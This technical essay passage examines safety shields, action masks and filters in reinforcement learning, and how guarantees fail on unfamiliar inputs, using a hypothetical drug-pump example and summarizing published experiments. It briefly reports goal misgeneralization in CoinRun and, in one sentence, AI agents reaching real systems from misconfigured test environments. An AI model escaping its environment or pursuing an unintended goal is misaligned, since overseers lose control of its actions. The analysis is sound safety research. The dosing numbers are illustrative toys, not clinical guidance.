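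A deep Q-network corrects its value estimates from experience. If the shield always blocks a dangerous corridor, the network never crashes there, so its estimate for that corridor depends on what it has learned about the safe, similar-looking corridors that the shield allowed.

The same thing happens in methods that adjust action probabilities directly, as Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show with a small calculation. A policy has four actions with equal logits. It takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The update then changes the four logits in these proportions:

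| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Action 3 masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

A masked action gets no correction during training. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the right update for the masked policy. Training therefore improves the network's performance with the mask in place, but removing the mask produces a different policy, whose performance training never measures.

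In a real network the actions share weights, so a masked action's logit still changes, but only as a side effect of training on the allowed actions. At a level of 10, the pump's mask allows doses from 0 to 7, and higher doses within that range earn more reward. A network that learns this trend may well score doses of 8 and 9 even higher, although training never rewarded an overdose.

Crediting an unsafe proposal with the reward of the shield's correction causes a related problem. If the shield corrects 9 to 7, proposing 9 earns as much as proposing 7, so the reward doesn't teach the learner to prefer the safe proposal. Pranger and Könighofer warn that such corrections can bias the learning signal.

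*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that once training has found an optimal policy, "the shield may be discarded". This is correct if the policy is a table listing the action taken in each state, because the shield allowed every action in the table. The claim doesn't follow for a network that also gives raw scores to blocked actions. The paper recommends keeping the shield on where the policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

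### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón also ran the removal test. Their agents played a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. At each step, the agent had to select a unit by its position on the map. Usually only two positions were valid, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest, and the mask blocked the others. They also trained agents without a mask, penalizing them for each invalid action. The table gives averages over four training runs, using the best of the four penalty sizes on each map for the penalized agents.

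| Map | Score with mask | Score after removing mask | Invalid selections per game after removal | Best score with penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 63.57 | 40.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 128.76 | 0.50 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 165.12 | 1.00 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 150.06 | 0.50 |

Huang and Ontañón emphasize that agents trained with a mask still behave usefully to some extent without it, and that they do much better than agents trained with penalties. The comparison with penalties holds on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, an agent trained with a well-chosen penalty did as well as the masked agent and better than the agent whose mask had been removed.

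A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps these agents spent most of their time on invalid selections. They could still score because an invalid selection in this game only wastes a step. Making 150 invalid selections per game would be disastrous if each one were a drug overdose, however many resources the worker collected.

### Penalizing blocked actions

If the learner gets no signal from blocked actions, the shield can supply one. The informed shields in Snake did this by lowering the network's value estimate for each blocked action, even though the snake never took it. At the strict threshold, this raised wins without a shield from 698 to 776, still well short of 870.

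Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the objective may be harder to learn because the penalty falls on actions that could lead to a collision later, rather than on the move that causes it. The size of the penalty may also have mattered. A corridor with a 2 percent risk of collision was penalized as heavily as losing a game, so the network could not learn from the penalty which risks were serious.

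Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, make the penalty proportional to the square of the correction. Suppose the pump's reward is 1 point per unit given and the penalty weight is 1. A proposal of 9 that becomes 7 earns 7 − 2² = 3 points, while a proposal of 7 earns 7. They argue that an optimal policy would therefore never need correcting, but add that this is not guaranteed for the policy that training finds. The squared penalty is very weak near the limit. A proposal of 7.1 loses only 0.01 points to the penalty, so a trained policy could easily keep proposing slightly too much. Without the filter, that proposal would bring the patient to 12.1.

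### Switching the shield off gradually

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) let agents practise without the shield before training ended. The agents moved through six grid worlds with incomplete information about their surroundings, and training lasted 5,000 episodes. In two of the settings, the shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes, then was either switched off at once or applied with a probability that fell gradually to zero. An episode could contain at most one violation.

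| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal worked far better than sudden removal. When the shield applies only some of the time, the agent experiences the results of occasional unsafe actions, but the shield still prevents most of the damage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* claims in its abstract that agents remain safe after the initial shielded phase. Five violations is close to that, but gradual removal does not prevent violations completely, as the paper's discussion acknowledges.

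In these experiments, agents trained with a shield that was later removed committed fewer violations than agents trained without one, the reverse of the result in Snake. The difference in procedure probably explains much of this reversal. Carr and colleagues kept training for 4,000 episodes after they began to remove the shield, while the Snake policies got no chance to adapt. The grid worlds were also hard to learn without help, so the unshielded agents were a weak comparison.

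*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests combining a limit on expected cost with gradual removal of the shield as the policy learns to respect that limit. This approach suits a simulator, but on a hospital ward each of the 27 violations the agent learned from would involve a real patient.

### Recent work on robots and language models

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) report the closest recent replication in *CBF-RL*. They trained policies in simulation with a filter that used a control barrier function to correct unsafe actions, with a reward for respecting the barrier, or with both. A policy trained with the filter alone did markedly worse once the filter was removed, while one trained with both still worked. A humanoid robot trained with both also avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter.

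This result is more favourable to penalties than the Snake experiment's. One possible reason is that the robot's actions vary continuously, so a correction shows the learner a nearby safe action, whereas a blocked corridor shows only that one choice was bad. The evidence that the robot is safe without the filter still comes from tests. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers controllers that satisfy the barrier condition. The filter ensures this during training, but there is no proof that the network satisfies the condition alone.

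No one seems to have published the equivalent experiment for language models, which would be to train a model under a grammar mask and then let it write without one. Tuccio and colleagues come close with GrammarRL, which trains on masked outputs, but they kept the mask on in all their tests. Unlike Huang and Ontañón's training, theirs computes updates from the unmasked probabilities. Raising the probability of a valid text that scores well therefore takes some probability from forbidden tokens, so the model may learn to avoid them, but lowering the probability of a valid text that scores badly can move some to forbidden tokens. Only a test without the mask would show which effect is stronger.

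Such a test would have to cover different ways of choosing tokens. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) studies models that fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The models were not trained under the constraint. On a task that required JSON, Dream-7B without the constraint got 63.9 percent right when it always chose the most likely tokens, but only 22.3 percent when it sampled at random, largely because more of its outputs broke the format. A developer who tested only the first setting would have overestimated how well the model follows the format without the constraint.

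### When a permanent shield is enough

Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one when deployed. This need not be a problem if the shield always stays on, since the policy then doesn't need to have learned safety, just as a driver with a working speed limiter doesn't need to watch the speedometer. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say explicitly that dependence on the filter does not matter if the filter is present during deployment.

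*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives theoretical support for this position. It proves that a policy can learn its task without information about the filter and, when run with the same filter, eventually perform as well as if training had taken the safety constraints into account. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats reliance on the filter as an advantage. Its robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections, and it says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical.

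The argument holds for a pump that leaves the factory with its shield built in and never changes, provided the shield checks every action in time and its model of the patient stays correct. The first condition can fail. The Snake shield has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait for an answer. Yang and colleagues removed their filter because humanoid robots have little spare computing power and noisy estimates of their own state.

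The simplest way to lose the constraint is to copy the network without it, because the weights are usually in one file and the shield is a separate program. A hospital that installs only the weights on a pump gets a policy that proposes 9 units, with nothing to correct the dose. Someone who downloads a language model and runs it without the grammar software also gets its unconstrained outputs. Neither user could foresee this from the earlier records, because those contain only corrected outputs.

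Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network, is also risky without the shield. When Carr and colleagues suddenly switched the shield off, an agent that had never broken the rule broke it in 1,867 of the next 4,000 episodes. Fine-tuning with the shield on avoids those violations, but the policy still gets no experience of what blocked actions do.

When a policy moves to a different system, the old shield may no longer be correct. If patients on the new ward retain 70 percent of the drug, a shield that assumes 50 percent will permit overdoses. Engineers can restore safety without retraining the policy by building a new shield from a new model, but the effect on performance is less certain. In Snake, the policy trained without a shield won 913 games when given one, so its performance did not suffer. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a small drone that followed its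 path poorly when they added a filter it had not trained with. Such a controller may keep pushing against the limit while the filter keeps stopping it, which makes the motion jerky.

Before any such change, a developer can run the removal test in a simulator. Counting interventions with the shield still on can give too optimistic a picture, because the count covers only the situations that the shield allows to arise. For example, a pump that trained with its shield on, with patients who all started at or below 12, has never treated anyone above 12. After its first unshielded overdose, it would have to choose a dose for a patient unlike any in its training.

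## What the guarantees are worth on unfamiliar inputs

A constrained pump will eventually treat patients unlike any in its training data. The drug level may then rise above 12, which means the limit has failed. Or the level may stay below 12 while the dose, though permitted, is wrong for the patient. A method can rule out one of these failures without preventing the other, but discussions of distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the cases met in use) often fail to distinguish them.

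### A patient who clears the drug slowly

Suppose a patient retains 0.9 of the drug from one step to the next, but the pump's dose cap, 12 − x/2, is based on retaining half. At a drug level of x = 12, the cap allows a dose of 6 when the correct cap for this patient is 1.2. The next level is then 0.9 × 12 + 6 = 16.8.

Later doses don't correct the mistake either. At a level of 16.8, the pump's formula still permits 3.6 units, which raises the patient's level to 18.72. If the pump keeps giving the highest permitted dose, each level is 0.4 times the previous one plus 12, so the levels approach 20. All these doses satisfy the constraint as the engineers wrote it.

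### A drug that nobody in the training data took

Consider again the rule of 2 units for every 10 kilograms of body weight. The network now receives the patient's weight x₁, in tens of kilograms, and the amount x₂ of a second drug the patient takes. Nobody in the training data took the second drug, so x₂ was always 0. The rules y = 2x₁ and y = 2x₁ + 1.4x₂ therefore give every training patient the same dose. They have the same error and the same violations on the training data, so neither the training loss nor a Lagrange multiplier can favour one of them.

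Gradient descent doesn't determine the weight on x₂, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to x₂ and therefore zero. If the weight started at 1.4, it stays at 1.4 unless the developer also penalizes large weights. The theorem of Braun and colleagues on linear networks shows more generally that the training data doesn't constrain the weights for any input direction absent from it.

For a 30-kilogram patient who takes 2 units of the second drug, the two rules give doses of 6 and 8.8 units. At a level of 4 the cap is 10, so both doses are feasible. If the second drug strengthens the first, the right dose might be 3, and both rules would give a wrong dose without breaking any limit. At a level of 10 the cap would cut 8.8 to 7, which reduces the harm from the wrong rule but doesn't correct the rule.

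In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. A shield against collisions would not have prevented this, since running to the end of the level breaks no rule. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure less frequent, much as including a few patients on the second drug in the training data would have distinguished the two dosing rules.

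### How each method fares

A projection layer keeps the dose at or below 12 − x/2 on every input. The slow patient's doses all met that condition, but the equation linking the dose to the next level did not hold for that patient. A limit on the output alone doesn't depend on such an equation. For example, a limit of 9 units on any single dose from a pump, or a requirement that a database query parse, holds on every input, however unfamiliar.

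Projection can produce worse outputs than necessary on unfamiliar inputs, even when those outputs satisfy the constraints. A network's raw outputs may be far off for inputs unlike its training data, and nearest-point projection moves any that exceed the limit to the boundary. If the network sets drug doses, the patients for whom its estimate is poorest may therefore get the highest dose allowed.

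Constrained decoding has a similar weakness. If an unusual prompt leads a language model to put 98 percent of its probability on asking the doctor a question, the program still receives a valid dose, chosen using only the remaining 2 percent.

A shield's guarantee holds as long as its model of the environment is accurate, so it can cover cases that were absent from the policy's training. If a pump trained only on patients below 6, the shield's list of safe doses for a patient at 11 is still as reliable as for any other level. The guarantee fails for the slow patient because the shield's model doesn't cover that case either. A configuration error can also make an assumption about the environment false. In 2026, for example, AI agents reached real systems from misconfigured test environments.

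Even with a correct shield, the policy still has to perform the task. In a grid world from *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a gate that is open throughout training stays closed until the third time step in the test. A shield with a correct model of the gate can prevent a collision, but the agent must choose between waiting and taking a detour, a choice it never faced in training.

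A Lagrangian limit is the most vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs, because at best it holds on average over the training distribution. Suppose the expected time above 12 in a one-day treatment is 0.1 hours, exactly the limit, and 5 percent of the patients on a new ward resemble none of those in training. If those patients spend the whole day above 12, the average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 24, or about 1.3 hours, thirteen times the limit.

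### What learning theory guarantees

Training never sees the whole distribution of patients, only a sample. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, work out when a limit that holds on the sample also holds for new cases from the same distribution. They consider a class of functions, such as all networks of a certain layout, a tolerated error ε and a failure probability δ. The class is learnable under constraints if, given enough samples, some procedure finds a function that meets these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

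- Its expected loss is at most ε above that of the best function that satisfies the constraints.
- It exceeds each limit on an average by at most ε.
- It meets each limit on individual cases for all but a fraction ε of them.

Their main theorem states that constraints don't make learning harder in this sense. If a class is learnable without constraints, it is also learnable with them, and the procedure is the obvious one of minimizing the loss on the sample while satisfying the constraints on the sample. The number of samples required is proportional to

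(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the functions in the class can fit. Halving ε takes about four times as much data. For large networks, d is at least of the order of the number of weights. With d at one million and ε = 0.01, the expression comes to ten billion, before multiplication by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. It is more useful for showing which kind of guarantee is possible than for certifying a particular network.

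Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem holds "for every distribution" of patients, provided new patients follow the same distribution as those in training. If they don't, the guarantee weakens. Suppose the pump breaks the limit for 1 percent of the training distribution, and no kind of patient is more than ten times as common on the new ward as in training. The pump then breaks the limit for at most 10 percent of patients there. Patients on the second drug were absent from training, so no such factor exists for them and the theorem implies nothing about them. A guarantee for new kinds of data needs a further assumption about how they relate to the old. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) uses the theory of constrained learning as one step towards such guarantees.

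Rare cases cause difficulties even without a distribution shift. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) study constraints that must hold with probability one. They point out that a model can meet several limits on averages even though no group of cases satisfies all the limits at once.

Their main negative result is that uniform convergence, which is enough for ordinary learning, is not enough for this kind. Uniform convergence means that sample averages approach the true averages for all functions in the class together. In the pump example, suppose one patient in 10,000 retains 0.9 of the drug, the others retain half, and the pump cannot tell them apart. A rule that is safe for everybody has to use the cap 12 − 0.9x. But a training sample of 1,000 patients has a 90 percent chance of containing nobody who retains 0.9, and training will then settle on 12 − x/2.

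Chamon and Ribeiro's conditions allow that outcome, since the rule fails for only one patient in 10,000 and treats the others better than the safe rule would. Boero and colleagues also require the loss not to be much lower than the lowest loss achievable by a function that meets the constraint everywhere. A lower loss suggests that training has exploited gaps in the sample. However large the sample, slow patients could be rare enough to be missing from it, so no sample size is sufficient for every distribution.

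Their remedy gives every training case its own Lagrange multiplier and caps the multipliers. A case has a very large multiplier if it strongly affects the best achievable loss but seldom appears in the data. The cap is equivalent to relaxing the constraint in a few cases, with a penalty for doing so. Learning from samples then becomes reliable, but only because the designer accepts some violations, probably for patients like the slow one. In a test on classifying workflows for coding agents, training with a limit on every case reduced the largest losses and made performance more even across data sources.

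When the functions are neural networks, training through multipliers adds an approximation error to the loss, but Chamon and Ribeiro prove that this error doesn't affect whether the constraints hold. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) notes the extreme case, in which the error is as large as the largest possible loss. These theorems then guarantee only that the constraints hold, which is also true of the pump that always gives 6 units.

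### Eight algorithms and one training patient

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far safety carries over to new patients in a diabetes treatment simulator. They trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals, using eight algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, including Lagrangian methods and CPO. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested it on others who differed in traits it couldn't observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

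Time in range is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the risk index gives more weight to dangerous extremes. The targets were a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5. The table shows five of the eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
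|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none of the seven met either target on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 points. The eighth, PCPO, never learned to control glucose, so its slight improvement means little.

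This was a severe test. A manufacturer would train on many patients, and the evaluation runs lasted seven simulated days, compared with one day in training. Kwon and colleagues also report clinical measures rather than the cost that training limited, although they checked that this cost rises with the risk index. Time in range mixes the two kinds of failure, since glucose that drifts to 190 is closer to poor treatment than to an emergency. Still, training a policy to keep one patient safe doesn't teach it what would keep another safe, and the results were consistent across seven algorithms, so it is hard to blame a flaw in any one of them.

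### Planning for the worst patient

A robust CMDP replaces the single model of the environment with a set of models and requires the expected cost to stay within the limit under each of them. The designer must choose the set, and the guarantee assumes the true environment belongs to it. The limit still applies to the average cost under each model, so individual runs can exceed it.

For the pump's hard limit, the same idea gives a worst-case cap on the dose. For patients who retain between 0.5 and 0.9 of the drug, for example, the cap is 12 − 0.9x, where x is the current drug level. With the highest permitted dose at every step, the level of a patient who retains 0.5 settles at about 8.6 instead of 12. A patient who retains 0.95 still goes over 12, because the permitted dose of 1.2 at a level of 12 brings the level to 12.6.

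Other robust methods guard against errors in what the policy observes. Andam and colleagues let an imaginary adversary change each measured quantity by up to a fixed amount at every step. They then use a Lagrange multiplier to maximize the normal reward while keeping the reward under the worst such changes above a minimum. This training prepares a pump for a sensor that reads 11 when the level is 12, but not for a slow patient, because the adversary changes only the measurements and not how the patient's body works.

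### Shields that adapt

A shield can estimate how the current patient responds instead of preparing for every patient at once. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) predict the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and use least squares to recompute the weights from recent observations. The shield subtracts a safety margin from each prediction and bases that margin on the size of recent errors.

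Adaptation helps only if the first observations come from situations with room for error. For the pump, the next level is bx + u, so a single observed step is enough to calculate b. If a slow patient starts at a level of 4 and gets a cautious dose of 1, the next level is 4.6, so b = (4.6 − 1)/4 = 0.9, and the shield correctly lowers the next cap to 12 − 0.9 × 4.6 = 7.86. If the same patient arrives at 12 and gets 6 units, the observed step also gives b = 0.9, but the level is already 16.8 and no dose can bring the next level below 15.12.

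The theorem for this shield bounds the long-run share of steps with a violation by

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ reflects how often the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 0.02, as in the experiments, the bound on violations is 2 percent of steps if a safe action is always available and 11.8 percent if ε̄ = 0.1. The theorem guarantees only that ε̄ is between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound allows a violation on every step. It also assumes that prediction errors under the new dynamics exceed the margin with probability at most δ, which is in doubt on an unfamiliar system. The paper warns of "false confidence" outside these assumptions.

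The tests used simulated robots with varying gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. These parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the test, which also had more obstacles. The adaptive shield, combined with a training penalty for risky actions, balanced reward and violations better than the six rival algorithms, even though the rivals received the true parameters as inputs. Violations became rarer but still occurred. Each method had three training runs.

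The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues also added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range by 14.15 points for PPO-Lag and 13.54 points for CPO. For type 1 patients, the average gain over the eight algorithms was 4.5 points. Some gains had drawbacks. For example, PPO-Lag's time in range rose by 4.46 points for type 2 patients without a pump, but their glucose also fluctuated more.

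This shield penalizes a dose if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast is too high by more than 10 with probability at most α, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α over the forecast period. The actual shield is looser because its penalties are finite, so the policy can still choose a dose that failed the check. The forecasts are also switched off while glucose is between 60 and 80, a range that includes the limit itself, to avoid overreacting to noise. Kwon and colleagues add that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. Because the shield adjusts the policy's own proposals, it did little for the worst policies, where fixed rules sometimes worked better.

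Sometimes the rule changes while the dynamics stay the same. A robot in an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, so the set of forbidden positions grows. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute a separate shield for each possible obstacle in advance. When the robot sees several obstacles, the software keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then deletes states with no remaining action, as in an ordinary safety game. The shield treats any area the robot hasn't seen as unsafe. In tests, the robots never collided, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than building a new shield. The method assumes that obstacles don't move, that the list of possible obstacles is complete, and that the errors in the robot's model have a known bound.

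### Falling back on a cautious action

A designer may know one action that is safe under much weaker assumptions than the rest. For the pump, that action is a dose of zero. Whether the patient retains half of the drug or 0.9 of it, a zero dose keeps anyone who starts at or below 12 within the limit, as long as the body doesn't produce the drug itself. Similarly, when glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the diabetes shield recommends carbohydrates and blocks all insulin, whatever the forecast.

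Such an action may still harm the patient, since withholding a drug can be as dangerous as an overdose. Some systems have no passive option. A hovering drone falls if its motors stop, so its fallback has to be a controller, which also needs a model. Haroon and colleagues tested their fallback controller on machines up to 30 percent lighter or heavier than the model assumed, without changing the model or the thresholds. Control remained stable in every case, while a conventional method for choosing the control intervals failed on two of the machines when they were lighter than assumed. With the lighter cart and pole, the fallback took over on 13.91 percent of steps, and the average interval between control decisions fell by 37 percent, to 0.201 seconds. Training on masses that varied by up to 40 percent removed this sensitivity while barely reducing normal performance.

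The fallback never activated on the three-dimensional drone, even with the wrong mass or added disturbances. Haroon and colleagues describe this as a property of the trained policy under the conditions they tested.

### Noticing that an input is unfamiliar

A fallback is most useful if something triggers it in time. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes a theoretical framework, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner must recognize when its guarantee no longer applies. The learner gets labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from the setting where the function will be used. It must either return a function with near-optimal error on the new cases or report a harmful shift. It must also accept new inputs that follow the reference distribution, so it cannot report a shift every time. The approach assumes that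 some function has low error on both the old and the new cases.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) applies this to neural networks by comparing moments, which are averages of powers and products of the inputs. When the moments match, only a limited share of new inputs can lie far from the familiar region. For example, if the average fourth power of some quantity is 3, at most 3 in 10,000 of its values can exceed 10 in absolute value, because 3/10⁴ = 0.0003.

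A hospital where many patients take the second drug would fail such a test, because the average of x₂ would no longer be 0, as it was in training. One such patient among thousands would hardly change the averages, so the test is better at guarding against a rise in the hospital's overall error rate than against an error on that patient. The test cannot detect the slow patient at all, because the pump's input is a level of 12, the same as for anyone else at that level, and only the response to a dose reveals the difference.

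Recorded raw doses, allowed masses and shield interventions can also warn of mistakes, but only those that would break the limit if it were not enforced. A network that gives the patient on the second drug 8.8 units at a level of 4 triggers no warning, because the dose is below the cap of 10.
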